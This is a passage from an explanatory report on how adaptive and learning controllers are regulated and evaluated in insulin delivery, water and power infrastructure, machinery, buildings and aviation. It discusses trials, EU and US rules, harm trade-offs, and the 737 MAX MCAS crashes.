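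The best-tested adaptive medical devices are automated insulin delivery systems. Each has a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every five minutes, a pump that delivers insulin through a thin tube or needle, and a controller that sets the dose. The control problem resembles the water tank, but it is much harder because no pump can take insulin back out, whereas the tank drains if the controller adds too much water. A dose keeps lowering blood sugar for several hours, and severe low blood sugar can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death.

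The amount of insulin each person needs depends on weight, age, diet, exercise, illness and hormones. With an ordinary pump, a doctor estimates a background rate for each part of the day, the insulin needed per gram of carbohydrate, and the drop in glucose that one unit causes. The doctor and patient then adjust these numbers by trial and error for years.

The iLet, a system from the American company Beta Bionics, starts with only the patient's body weight and works out its other settings itself. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of such systems, describes three algorithms in the iLet. One sets the background insulin, one adds corrections when glucose is high, and one handles meals. The patient announces each meal and picks one of three sizes instead of counting carbohydrates.

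A simplified version of the meal rule, with invented numbers, shows how this works. The controller gives 6 units when a patient announces a usual breakfast. Glucose stays high afterwards, and the corrections add another 2 units, so the breakfast needed 8. The controller then moves the next dose a quarter of the way:

new dose = old dose + 0.25 × (insulin needed − old dose) = 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 units

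If breakfast keeps needing 8 units, the dose reaches about 7.4 after four breakfasts. One unusually large meal cannot shift it far.

This is close to classical adaptive control because engineers chose the equation and each number that changes has a plain meaning. A doctor can judge whether a breakfast dose of 7.4 units is plausible.

Other limits apply regardless of what the controller has learned. Controllers subtract insulin still active from earlier doses when calculating a new one, and they reduce or stop delivery when glucose is low or falling. Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ gives at most one automatic correction an hour, set at 60% of the calculated amount and capped at 6 units. Medtronic's 780G, which the review describes as a proportional-integral-derivative controller with adaptive learning, has a ceiling on its automatic background delivery. It alerts the user if delivery stays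 at the ceiling for hours, which may mean that the sensor is wrong or the tube is blocked.

Adaptation still carries risks within these limits. Steroid drugs can sharply increase the insulin a person needs, and the controller will raise its doses over several days. When the patient stops taking the steroids, the learned doses are too high until the controller lowers them. The MH-96 in the X-15 failed in a similar way, when its gain stayed high as the air thickened. The insulin controller is safer in this respect because low glucose cuts delivery immediately, before the slower adaptation has lowered the learned doses.

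The FDA cleared the iLet in 2023 and classes its dosing software as an "interoperable automated glycemic controller". It has written special controls for this type of device, which are requirements that apply only to that type. Manufacturers must supply clinical data that represent the device's intended users and show that those users can operate it. They must also show that treatment stays safe when the sensor or pump loses its connection, and link every identified hazard to a safeguard they have tested in the final design.

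The special controls set no numerical dose limit and do not distinguish adaptive controllers from fixed ones. They require the manufacturer to trace hazards to safeguards. The manufacturer must therefore show what prevents a dangerous dose, but need not explain in advance why a patient's breakfast dose will be 7.4 units.

These daily adjustments don't need a PCCP either. The FDA reviewed the adjustment method and its limits as part of the device, so a pump that moves from 6 units to 6.5 is doing what the agency cleared it to do. For insulin, the FDA has in effect accepted that an approved design can consist of a learning method with fixed limits, a question that aviation law leaves open.

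### The bionic pancreas trial

The main evidence for the iLet is a 2022 randomised trial, described in *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report. Researchers assigned 440 people with type 1 diabetes, including 165 children and teenagers, to one of three groups for 13 weeks. One group used the iLet with standard fast-acting insulin, and an adults-only group used it with a faster type. The control group kept its usual treatment and received the same glucose sensor. At the start, 31% of participants already used another automated system.

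The Bionic Pancreas Research Group published the main comparison, between 219 people using the iLet with standard insulin and 107 receiving usual care. The measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months.

| Result after 13 weeks | iLet | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| HbA1c at the end | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Severe low blood sugar, events per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

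After adjustment for initial differences between the groups, the iLet lowered HbA1c by half a percentage point more than usual care, a substantial benefit. Time with very low glucose was about the same in both groups. Severe episodes, which require another person's help, were more frequent with the iLet, but the rates correspond to only about ten episodes with the iLet and three with usual care. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. The trial therefore gives no good reason to think that the iLet causes severe episodes, but it can't rule that out.

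The iLet trial also does not show that adaptation produced the benefit. Most people in the control group had no automated controller, so they differed from iLet users in more than adaptation. A direct test would compare the iLet with the same device with its learned doses frozen. The nearest available comparison is an indirect one with Control-IQ, which relies largely on settings that doctors and patients enter. In a 2019 trial, Control-IQ users gained 11 percentage points more time in the target glucose range than the control group. The iLet's advantage over usual care was also 11 points. The two trials enrolled different people, so this does not show that the devices are equal, but it suggests that most of the gain comes from dosing insulin automatically in response to glucose readings. The clearer benefit of adaptation is that patients no longer have to count carbohydrates or tune settings,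 which matters most to those who could not do so well.

Later evidence is broader but not much more conclusive. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, pools four studies and finds HbA1c reductions of 0.5 to 0.6 points with minimal increases in low blood sugar. All four lasted 13 weeks and are probably overlapping reports from the 2022 trial and its follow-up, so they should not count as four separate confirmations. For the 780G, *Closed-loop therapy* cites records from more than 100,000 users, who spent 72% of their time in the target range and 2%, or about half an hour a day, below it, but these records have no control group. In a 2025 randomised trial, Kudva and colleagues tested an updated Control-IQ on 319 people with type 2 diabetes. HbA1c fell by 0.6 points more with the system than in the control group, and one person using it had an episode of severe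 low blood sugar.

### When frozen models go out of date

A medical model can become less accurate without changing. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict kidney injury in patients at American veterans' hospitals, left them unchanged, and followed their performance for nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overstated the risk. A doctor who treated everyone whose predicted risk was above a fixed threshold would therefore have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

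Sudden changes do more damage. Many American hospitals use a model from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 changed the mix of patients in 2020, while the model stayed the same. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who set off its alerts rose from 9% to 21% across 24 hospitals. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

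Drift is a reason to update models, but not necessarily to let them learn without human oversight. Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when a hospital retrains a model that doctors already act on. If the model flags a patient as at risk of dying and the doctors save that patient, the record is of a patient with alarming signs who survived. A model retrained on such records learns to treat those signs as harmless. After one round of retraining, with sensitivity held at 90%, the simulated models lost between 9% and 39% of their specificity. A model that learns continually could lose specificity in the same way without anyone noticing.

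So far, the FDA has responded to drift by asking for monitoring. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance discusses plans for detecting drift after a device goes on sale. A manufacturer that finds drift can then retrain the model under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and test it before release.

### Europe's version

European law reaches a similar position through different rules. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a notified body, which is a private organization designated by a government, certifies all but the lowest-risk devices. The manufacturer needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The AI Act adds a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. If the provider specified a change in advance and the first assessment covered it, the change does not count as a "substantial modification", so it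 does not require a new assessment under the Act.

That provision is close to a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Europe and the United States differ little on this question, and the adaptive 780G is on sale in both, although *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* contrasts a precautionary Europe with a permissive United States.

### Why medicine tolerates more change

Aviation and rail can usually replace an adaptive controller with a fixed one that works. For insulin, the alternative is a person who adjusts the doses by hand, often with less data, and who sleeps for a third of the day. If regulators banned devices from learning in service, that person would still have to change the doses.

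Medicine also accepts failure rates that other industries would not, because both the untreated disease and existing treatments cause harm. The rate of severe lows under usual care in the 2022 trial works out to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly 12,000 times the aviation target for catastrophic failures. Most people recover from a severe low, so the events are not equivalent. But regulators can measure rates of this size. The iLet group accumulated about 480,000 hours in 13 weeks, more than the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁵. An aircraft manufacturer would need thousands of times as many hours to support its claim, and cannot randomly assign passengers to an untested controller.

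A third difference is that a pump which learns a wrong dose harms one patient, while an aircraft or an interlocking can kill hundreds. This holds only for what each pump learns by itself. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of the iPhone app for one of its pumps because the app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA listed 224 reported injuries and no deaths. The app was not trained on data and did not adapt to anyone, but the fault reached many patients because they had all installed the same update. Using the FDA's distinction between local and global changes, a regulator can let each pump adjust one patient's doses within tested limits, and still require staged release and a way to restore the old version for any update that goes to every patient, whether or not the update contains a learned model.

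## What do the rules for power, water and industrial plant say?

A faulty controller at a pumping station can cut off a whole town's water, yet waterworks controllers generally don't need the kind of approval the FDA gives insulin pumps. Cyber-security agencies advise plant owners, the EU's AI Act binds mainly the companies that supply AI systems, and the EU's Machinery Regulation binds the companies that build machines. Nuclear and electricity-grid regulators have their own rules. Most of these rules add checks on trained components but leave the choice of controller to the owner or manufacturer.

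### From the pump to the office

Engineers often use the Purdue Model to sort the computers on an industrial site into levels, from the equipment touching the physical process up to the business offices. In their guidance on operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC list the kinds of AI that owners use, or might use, at each level. The waterworks examples below are added for illustration.

| Level | What is there | At a waterworks | Typical use of AI |
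|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, pump, float switch | None, but the devices supply data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small computer running the two-gain equation | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Local supervision | Screens on which an operator watches the tanks | Models that detect early signs of faulty equipment |
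| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Stored records from every tank | Models that predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Planning, purchasing, billing | Language models and agents, sometimes working on exported plant data |

Most AI at levels 0 to 3 consists of models that predict or classify, while language models usually stay in the offices. That separation is less protective than it looks, because a program far from the valves can still weaken a safety function. Suppose a language model at level 4 plans maintenance and proposes testing the float switch every two years instead of every year. A switch that has failed silently stays broken until someone tests it, so on average:

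chance of failing when needed ≈ rate of silent failures × time between tests / 2

With an invented rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ silent failures an hour and yearly tests, the chance of failure when the system is needed is about 0.9%, within the 1% limit for SIL 2. Testing every two years raises it to about 1.8%, which meets only SIL 1, so the language model would have lowered the integrity level without changing anything in the control loop.

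### The advice of December 2025

The agencies released their guidance on 3 December 2025. NSA (2025), one of the nine, summarises part of it as a recommendation to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. In the full document, the agencies ask owners to consider whether "an established capability meets their needs" before pursuing a newer, more complex AI system, and to compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and effect on safety.

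This comes closer to a minimum-capability rule than anything else in the infrastructure texts, but it is weaker because owners only have to consider the established option and may then reject it. "Established" also does not mean fixed or simple, since the agencies note that infrastructure engineers have used machine learning for many years.

The agencies illustrate such an assessment with a fictional company that wants a model to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company would consider the project a success if downtime fell by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. An owner needs to know whether a cheap vibration alarm would do as well before choosing the more complex system, but these targets only compare the model with current practice.

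The agencies also ask owners to compare a model's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a company has 1,000 generators that each fail about once in ten years, and a model checks them all every month. About eight will fail in a given month. If the model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy machines, it will raise about 57 alarms, of which seven or eight will be real. Operators may stop checking the alarms if about seven in eight are false.

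The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they advise owners to use safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. So the agencies anticipate AI that changes control logic and do not advise against it outright.

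A person can step in only if there is time. If a faulty model ran the tank's pump at 1.5 cubic metres a minute, the water would rise from 2 metres to the float switch at 2.5 metres in about 40 seconds. An operator would be unlikely to catch this fault, though they could review a new weekly pumping schedule. For fast processes, the more useful advice is to set thresholds at which control returns automatically to a system without AI. The waterworks might, for example, switch back to the two-gain equation whenever the level is more than 20 centimetres from its target.

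An owner who follows that advice has to keep the old controller installed, tested and ready, and keep staff who can run it. The agencies warn that people lose manual skills when they rely on AI. A comparison with the established option should therefore count the fallback as part of the AI system's cost.

The agencies write that AI "such as LLMs" almost certainly should not make safety decisions, partly because AI can invent plausible but false information. This advice could cover all trained models or only those with this weakness. The narrower reading fits the rest of the document better, because the document lists maintaining a known safe state among the uses for small pre-trained models at level 1. On that reading, the agencies advise against language models in safety functions but do not recommend a rule against all learned parts.

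They don't recommend a rule against learning in service either. They advise owners to keep refining models with new plant data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. Developers can follow these steps with a frozen model that they retrain and release again, but they can't with a controller that changes its weights every minute.

All of this is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding. Owners can write it into their own contracts. The agencies suggest terms that require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products and that set conditions under which the owner can switch those features off.

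### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as "high-risk" when it serves as a safety component in running electricity, water, gas or heating supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the approach as mitigation instead of prohibition. Suppliers may sell a high-risk system if they reduce its remaining risk to an acceptable level, and should not deploy it if they cannot.

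Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. Recital 55 of the Act, as published by the consultancy DATUREX, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or the plant but are "not necessary" for the plant to function. The float switch fits this description because the tank fills and drains without it, but the controller that holds the water at 2 metres does not fit.

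The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, uses a broader definition. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, convenience or performance do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A network that adjusts the pump to save electricity could be high-risk if its failure might flood a room where people work.

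Whether it would be high-risk with a working float switch is less clear. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples from the European Commission, which suggest that independent protection matters. A model that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working without it. Nor is a model that forecasts electricity demand, where other systems handle the core safety functions. If regulators apply this reasoning to controllers, an owner who keeps a separate fixed safety system could use a trained network above it with few duties under the Act.

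Other examples are harder to reconcile. The Commission classifies a model that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdown, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. The difference presumably lies in how critical the decision is, but the same program might do both jobs. The Commission also excludes from the high-risk category a model that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, because the link to harm is indirect, though it acknowledges that the model's errors could affect grid stability.

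The maintenance planner that halved the tests of the float switch falls into a similar gap. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the draft guidelines count detecting maintenance needs as a safety function if neglecting them could directly compromise the plant. The guidelines exclude systems that merely support or optimise. A supplier could describe the planner as either kind of system.

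The draft guidelines add another condition, that the authorities must have designated the owner as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same trained pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at a large city's waterworks but outside this category at a small town's. This distinction makes sense if the purpose is to protect national supply, but less sense if it is to protect people near the tank.

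These guidelines are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, a newsletter article, reports that the Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The draft came before the July definition, so some of its examples may change.

### Learning after sale

Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires suppliers of high-risk systems that keep learning to deal with the feedback loops described earlier, such as when a tank controller learns mainly from the levels it maintains. It also suggests backup or fail-safe plans as a way to make any high-risk system robust.

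Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, a supplier must have a high-risk system reassessed after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same owner. According to the Service Desk's *Recital 128*, a new operating system or software architecture can be enough to require reassessment. As with medical devices, learning that the supplier planned and assessed in advance is exempt.

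Suppose a supplier sells a pressure monitor that learns what is normal for each street. The supplier states that the alarm limit will start at 3 bar and stay between 2.5 and 3.5 bar, moving by no more than 0.1 bar a week. It tests the monitor across that range. The limit can then drift from 3 to 2.6 bar over a month without a new assessment. If the supplier later wants to allow 2 bar, it has to assess the system again.

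That supplier was careful, but the rule doesn't specify how precisely a supplier must describe a change for it to count as determined in advance. Another supplier might write only that the model "will adapt to local conditions", which would allow almost anything. The FDA guards against this by reviewing a manufacturer's plan before it takes effect.

The EU has no equivalent outside review for infrastructure. According to the July amendments, biometric systems are currently the only high-risk systems the Act lists by purpose that involve an outside assessment body. The supplier of the pressure monitor therefore assesses its own plan. This is the weakest part of the Act's treatment of learning systems, because a plan that is too permissive may be discovered only after an accident.

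The Act relies instead on checks after sale. Suppliers must monitor their systems in use, partly to catch risks from continued learning, according to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must also report serious incidents, which include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A water company would usually notice such a disruption, but it might not discover that an alarm limit had drifted too low until a pipe burst.

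None of these duties applies yet to infrastructure. The July amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
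| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already in use by 2 December 2027, other than those intended for public authorities, remain exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of system, so a supplier that has sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. Plant often stays in service for decades, so many trained controllers could remain exempt for a long time. If a controller keeps learning, it is unclear whether its weights are part of its design, a question aviation law has also left open. If they are, the controller's own learning could eventually end its exemption.

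### Machines that evolve

The Machinery Regulation is stricter about learning in one respect, because it requires an outside body to assess some products that learn. Six categories of product need this assessment, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Four are mechanical, including vehicle lifts and the guards on certain drive shafts. The other two are safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform safety functions, and machines with built-in systems that do the same.

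The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) also requires that a product on this list present a serious potential risk and meet one of four further conditions, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing new technology. Both apply to machine learning. But the Commission can remove a category from the list, so the stricter treatment could end once standards and methods improve.

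The regulation's Articles 1 to 6 do not define "self-evolving". For example, a metal press may need to stop when a worker's hand comes near. A light curtain, which stops the press when something breaks a row of beams, does this without learning. A camera with a network that keeps training on the factory floor is clearly self-evolving. The disputed case is a camera whose network learned to recognise hands before sale and has been frozen since.

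Intertek (2025), a testing company, holds that the frozen network also counts as self-evolving, because it evolved during training and the results appear during operation. Intertek would gain work from this reading. The wording gives the reading only limited support, since legislators who meant to cover every trained model could have written "machine learning". The purpose of the list supports the reading better, because a manufacturer can struggle to assess the risks of a frozen network for much the same reasons as those of a learning one.

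Under the narrow reading, an outside assessment is required only if the system learns in service, while Intertek's reading requires one for any learned part in a safety function. Until courts or official guidance settle the matter, a cautious manufacturer would probably send the frozen camera for assessment too.

That assessment may be the only one the learning camera gets. Under the regulation, a later change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures. A manufacturer who sells a camera that learns has foreseen that it will change. If the network slowly became worse at recognising gloved hands, the manufacturer could argue that no substantial modification had taken place. The outside body therefore needs to examine the limits on learning at the start.

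The July amendments moved machinery into the group of products, including aircraft and trains, that mostly follow their own industry's rules instead of the AI Act. The Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The new requirements could take until August 2028 to arrive. From January 2027 until then, an outside body will have to assess the learning camera under the regulation's general safety requirements, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act if those are ready.

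### Nuclear plants, grids and state law

The Machinery Regulation exempts machinery made for nuclear installations if complying with it could undermine nuclear safety. Nuclear regulators have their own, much older requirements. American rules require a reactor's protection system to keep working after any single failure, and to fail into a safe state. Installing several copies of one trained network would protect only against hardware faults. The British regulator expects two separate arguments for computer-based safety systems, one based on the quality of the development work and one on independent checks of the finished product. A frozen network could undergo such checks, but one that kept learning in service would no longer be the product that was checked.

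The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. It offers principles instead of binding requirements and does not ban trained components. The regulators suggest that developers consider both how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A model that helps engineers search maintenance records would therefore need very different evidence from one that can shut down a reactor.

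The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the main rules for the North American power grid. In the United States, its reliability standards are binding once federal energy regulators approve them. One standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to keep a record of the software on their more important control systems and to authorise changes to it. It was written for security and is not specific to AI. A utility could use this process to install a new version of a frozen model, much like any other update. A model that changed its own weights every minute would fit this process badly, although the standard does not clearly treat weights as software.

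Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys AI to control a critical facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as that of the US standards institute NIST. The law does not prescribe any type of controller. It also allows the state government to limit the lawful private use of computing only where the limit is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A state agency that wanted to require fixed controllers in private waterworks might therefore have to show that lighter measures would not protect the public. This would probably be easier to show for the float switch than for the pump's efficiency settings.

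| Rule | Binding? | Learned parts | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and partners | No | Advises against language models in safety decisions; adds checks for others | Adds checks |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Adds checks for safety components | Adds checks; planned changes need no new assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment in safety functions, if Intertek's reading is right | Outside assessment in safety functions |
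| Joint nuclear paper | No | No bar; suggests more evidence as consequences and autonomy grow | No bar |
| NERC's CIP-010 | Yes, in the United States | No bar; utilities must authorise software changes | No explicit bar, but a poor fit |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | Requires a risk management policy | Requires a risk management policy |

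## When does a fixed controller do less harm than an adaptive one?

Most infrastructure rules leave the owner or manufacturer to decide whether a controller that adapts is worth its risks. That means weighing two very different kinds of harm: the small losses of ordinary days, such as wasted electricity, and the rare serious accident. A simple sum puts both on one scale:

yearly harm = L + p × S

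L is the everyday loss over a year, p is the probability of a serious accident in that year, and S is the severity of the accident, in the same units as L. If F is a fixed controller and A an adaptive one, F does less harm when:

(pA − pF) × S > LF − LA

The left side is the extra accident harm that comes with adapting, and the right side is what adapting saves on ordinary days.

### Two floods

In this invented example, a water company measures harm in thousands of pounds. An adaptive controller would save £2,000 of electricity a year on one tank, so LF − LA is 2. The fixed controller floods the site about once in 1,000 years, so pF is 0.001. If the tank stands in a field, a flood costs £100,000, so S is 100. The adaptive controller does more harm once its annual flood probability, pA, exceeds 0.001 + 2/100 = 0.021, so it could cause 20 times as many floods as the fixed controller and still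 be the better choice.

If the same tank stands above a hospital ward, a flood might do £10 million of harm, so S is 10,000. The limit falls to 0.001 + 2/10,000 = 0.0012, and one extra flood every 5,000 years cancels the saving.

The last column below applies the earlier formula for failure-free testing, with tank-years in place of hours.

| Everyday saving (LF − LA) | Severity (S) | A does more harm above | Flood-free tank-years needed to show that A is below the limit |
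|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.021 | 140 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.0012 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.003 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.021 | 140 |

An adaptive controller that greatly reduces everyday harm can therefore do less harm overall than a fixed one, even if its failures are severe. Insulin delivery is like the case in the bottom row, because badly adjusted doses harm patients every day.

### An accident rate that nobody knows

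The company will rarely know pA. Uncertainty doesn't change the sum by itself, because expected harm depends only on the average of the possible values. But a small chance of a very bad value raises the average a lot. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the adaptive controller is exactly as safe as the fixed one, and think there is a 10% chance that it is ten times as dangerous:

average pA = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019

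That is far below the limit for the field but well above the limit for the hospital. The company should keep the fixed controller over the ward, even though it believes the adaptive one is probably just as safe. The chance that the adaptive controller is safer than expected can't offset the chance that it is more dangerous here, because the probability of a flood cannot fall below zero. If there were instead a 10% chance that the controller never floods anything, the average would drop only from 0.001 to 0.0009.

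The argument assumes that the company knows pF better than pA. That is reasonable for a two-gain controller with decades of service, but a fixed controller finished last month has no such record.

### What learning saved in one house

Outside medicine, researchers have tried learned control most often in heating and cooling. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran two advanced controllers for a month each in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana, where both adjusted the thermostat of an electric heat pump.

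The first controller used model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of how the house gains and loses heat, and revises the plan as new measurements arrive. The researchers fitted the model to a month of data and then kept it fixed. The second controller used reinforcement learning. It also started from past data, but it updated its parameters every day during operation. The baseline was the ordinary thermostat, following the occupants' settings.

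| | Thermostat alone | Frozen model | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather | – | 18% | 21% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 4% to 31% | 3% to 38% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11% | 8% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Estimated share of people who would feel uncomfortable | 7% | 10% | 14% |

The learning controller seems to have saved slightly more energy, mainly by keeping the house colder, and the occupants complained of discomfort three times. When adjusted for indoor temperature, the frozen model's savings were slightly larger. Neither difference is statistically significant.

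LF − LA is up to a fifth of the heating electricity when the fixed controller is the thermostat, but it could be zero when the fixed controller is the frozen model. In that case the inequality reduces to pA > pF, and learning in service does more harm if it makes accidents even slightly more likely. A serious accident seems unlikely in this house, because the manufacturer's own controls still ran the heat pump, but the same reasoning would matter a great deal in a chemical plant.

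The trial is small, covering one house with 23 usable days for each advanced controller, and the learning controller ran two winters after the other. A month is also too short to show whether continual learning helps when the house changes, for example when the owners replace the windows. Most of the learning controller's parameters were still changing at the end of the month, and its estimate of the effect of sunshine had turned negative, which implausibly suggests that the sun cooled the house. But the researchers estimate that setting up the learning controller in another house would take about six working days, compared with nine for the frozen model.

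Earlier residential trials of reinforcement learning reported similar or larger savings, but Mulayim and colleagues found only four, with 43 days of testing in total. One in Tennessee in 2020 cut costs by 11% to 21% over five days, compared with a simulated baseline. Two in a Swiss demonstration building saved 27% over five days and 26% to 32% over 30 days, compared with measured baselines. In a commercial test building, other researchers saved just over 50% with predictive control and 48% with reinforcement learning. When controllers failed there, the cause was often a communication error rather than the control method.

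### Savings that leak through the wall

Many trials of advanced heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) control in larger buildings overstate the savings. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) explain why in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. (Kircher also worked on the house trial.) Researchers often let the new controller run a few rooms and report the savings for those rooms alone. If the controller lets a room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and the old controller there has to supply that heat.

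When energy prices change slowly, the size of the error depends only on the walls:

overestimate / true saving = heat flow per degree to other rooms / heat flow per degree to outdoors

In one simulated example, a new controller runs a quarter of a building during five cold days. Heating costs in that quarter fall from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%, but the cost of heating the rest rises by $1.21. The whole building therefore saves 62 cents out of $40.66, or 1.5%. The overestimate is about twice the true saving, as expected when the inner walls let through twice as much heat as the outer ones. For a room with no outside wall, higher heating costs elsewhere would cancel the entire apparent saving.

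Of 80 field trials in commercial buildings, only 34 controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for this leakage. The problem affects every kind of advanced controller, so it does not favour fixed models over learning ones. But it shrinks LF − LA for both when the alternative is an ordinary thermostat. The house trial avoids the problem because each controller ran the whole house.

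### Data centres and power grids

Data centres use a lot of cooling and record almost everything, which should suit learned control. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports low double-digit percentage cuts in cooling costs compared with hand-chosen settings. It also finds that evidence from real installations lags behind the development of algorithms. Simplified assumptions have inflated some simulated savings, and some learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions kept changing.

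A hand-set baseline doesn't show what a good fixed controller could do. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulation study of liquid cooling, used a published set of fixed rules, ASHRAE Guideline 36, as its baseline. One learned design controlled the temperature and flow of the coolant but not the valves that distribute it, and kept temperatures in the desired range less well than the fixed rules did. Learned controllers could do better by sending coolant to the busiest equipment, whereas the fixed rules wasted some on idle machines. An engineer might well get part of that gain by adding a rule that opens each valve according to the load.

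For power grids, there seems to be no published field trial that compares a learned controller on a live network with a well-tuned conventional one. Proponents of learned control therefore cannot yet give a measured value for LF − LA for grids, where S may be a national blackout.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes show how badly a manufacturer can misjudge a fixed controller. Engineers wrote all the rules for MCAS, a software function on the 737 MAX. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, according to Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB. On 10 March 2019, a similar malfunction brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX and killed 157 people, according to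 HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

In its October 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, the Indonesian investigator KNKT found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement left sensor by about 21 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and on this flight it used the miscalibrated one. It could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Whenever the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS reset and could push it down again. By the end, the pilots were pulling on the controls with more than 100 pounds of force, against a regulatory limit of 75.

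Boeing had graded the effect of a mistaken MCAS activation as "major", two grades below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. But the flight manuals did not mention MCAS, and Boeing's simulator tests had not included a false activation that moved the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. Because of the grade, Boeing did not have to do the more detailed failure analysis that could have exposed the weakness of relying on a single sensor. In the harm comparison, Boeing set S too low, so nobody examined pF closely enough.

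Software was only part of the cause. KNKT lists nine contributing factors, including maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and reached their destination.

Boeing revised MCAS by adding more fixed logic. The system now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once per event, and it can never move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. Nothing in the investigation suggests that a learning controller would have prevented the crash, and one that relied on the same sensor would have received the same false reading. The X-15's adaptive-gain controller and the original, fixed MCAS both failed in conditions that nobody had tested.

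### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years. It was also the first in Europe set off by excessive voltage.

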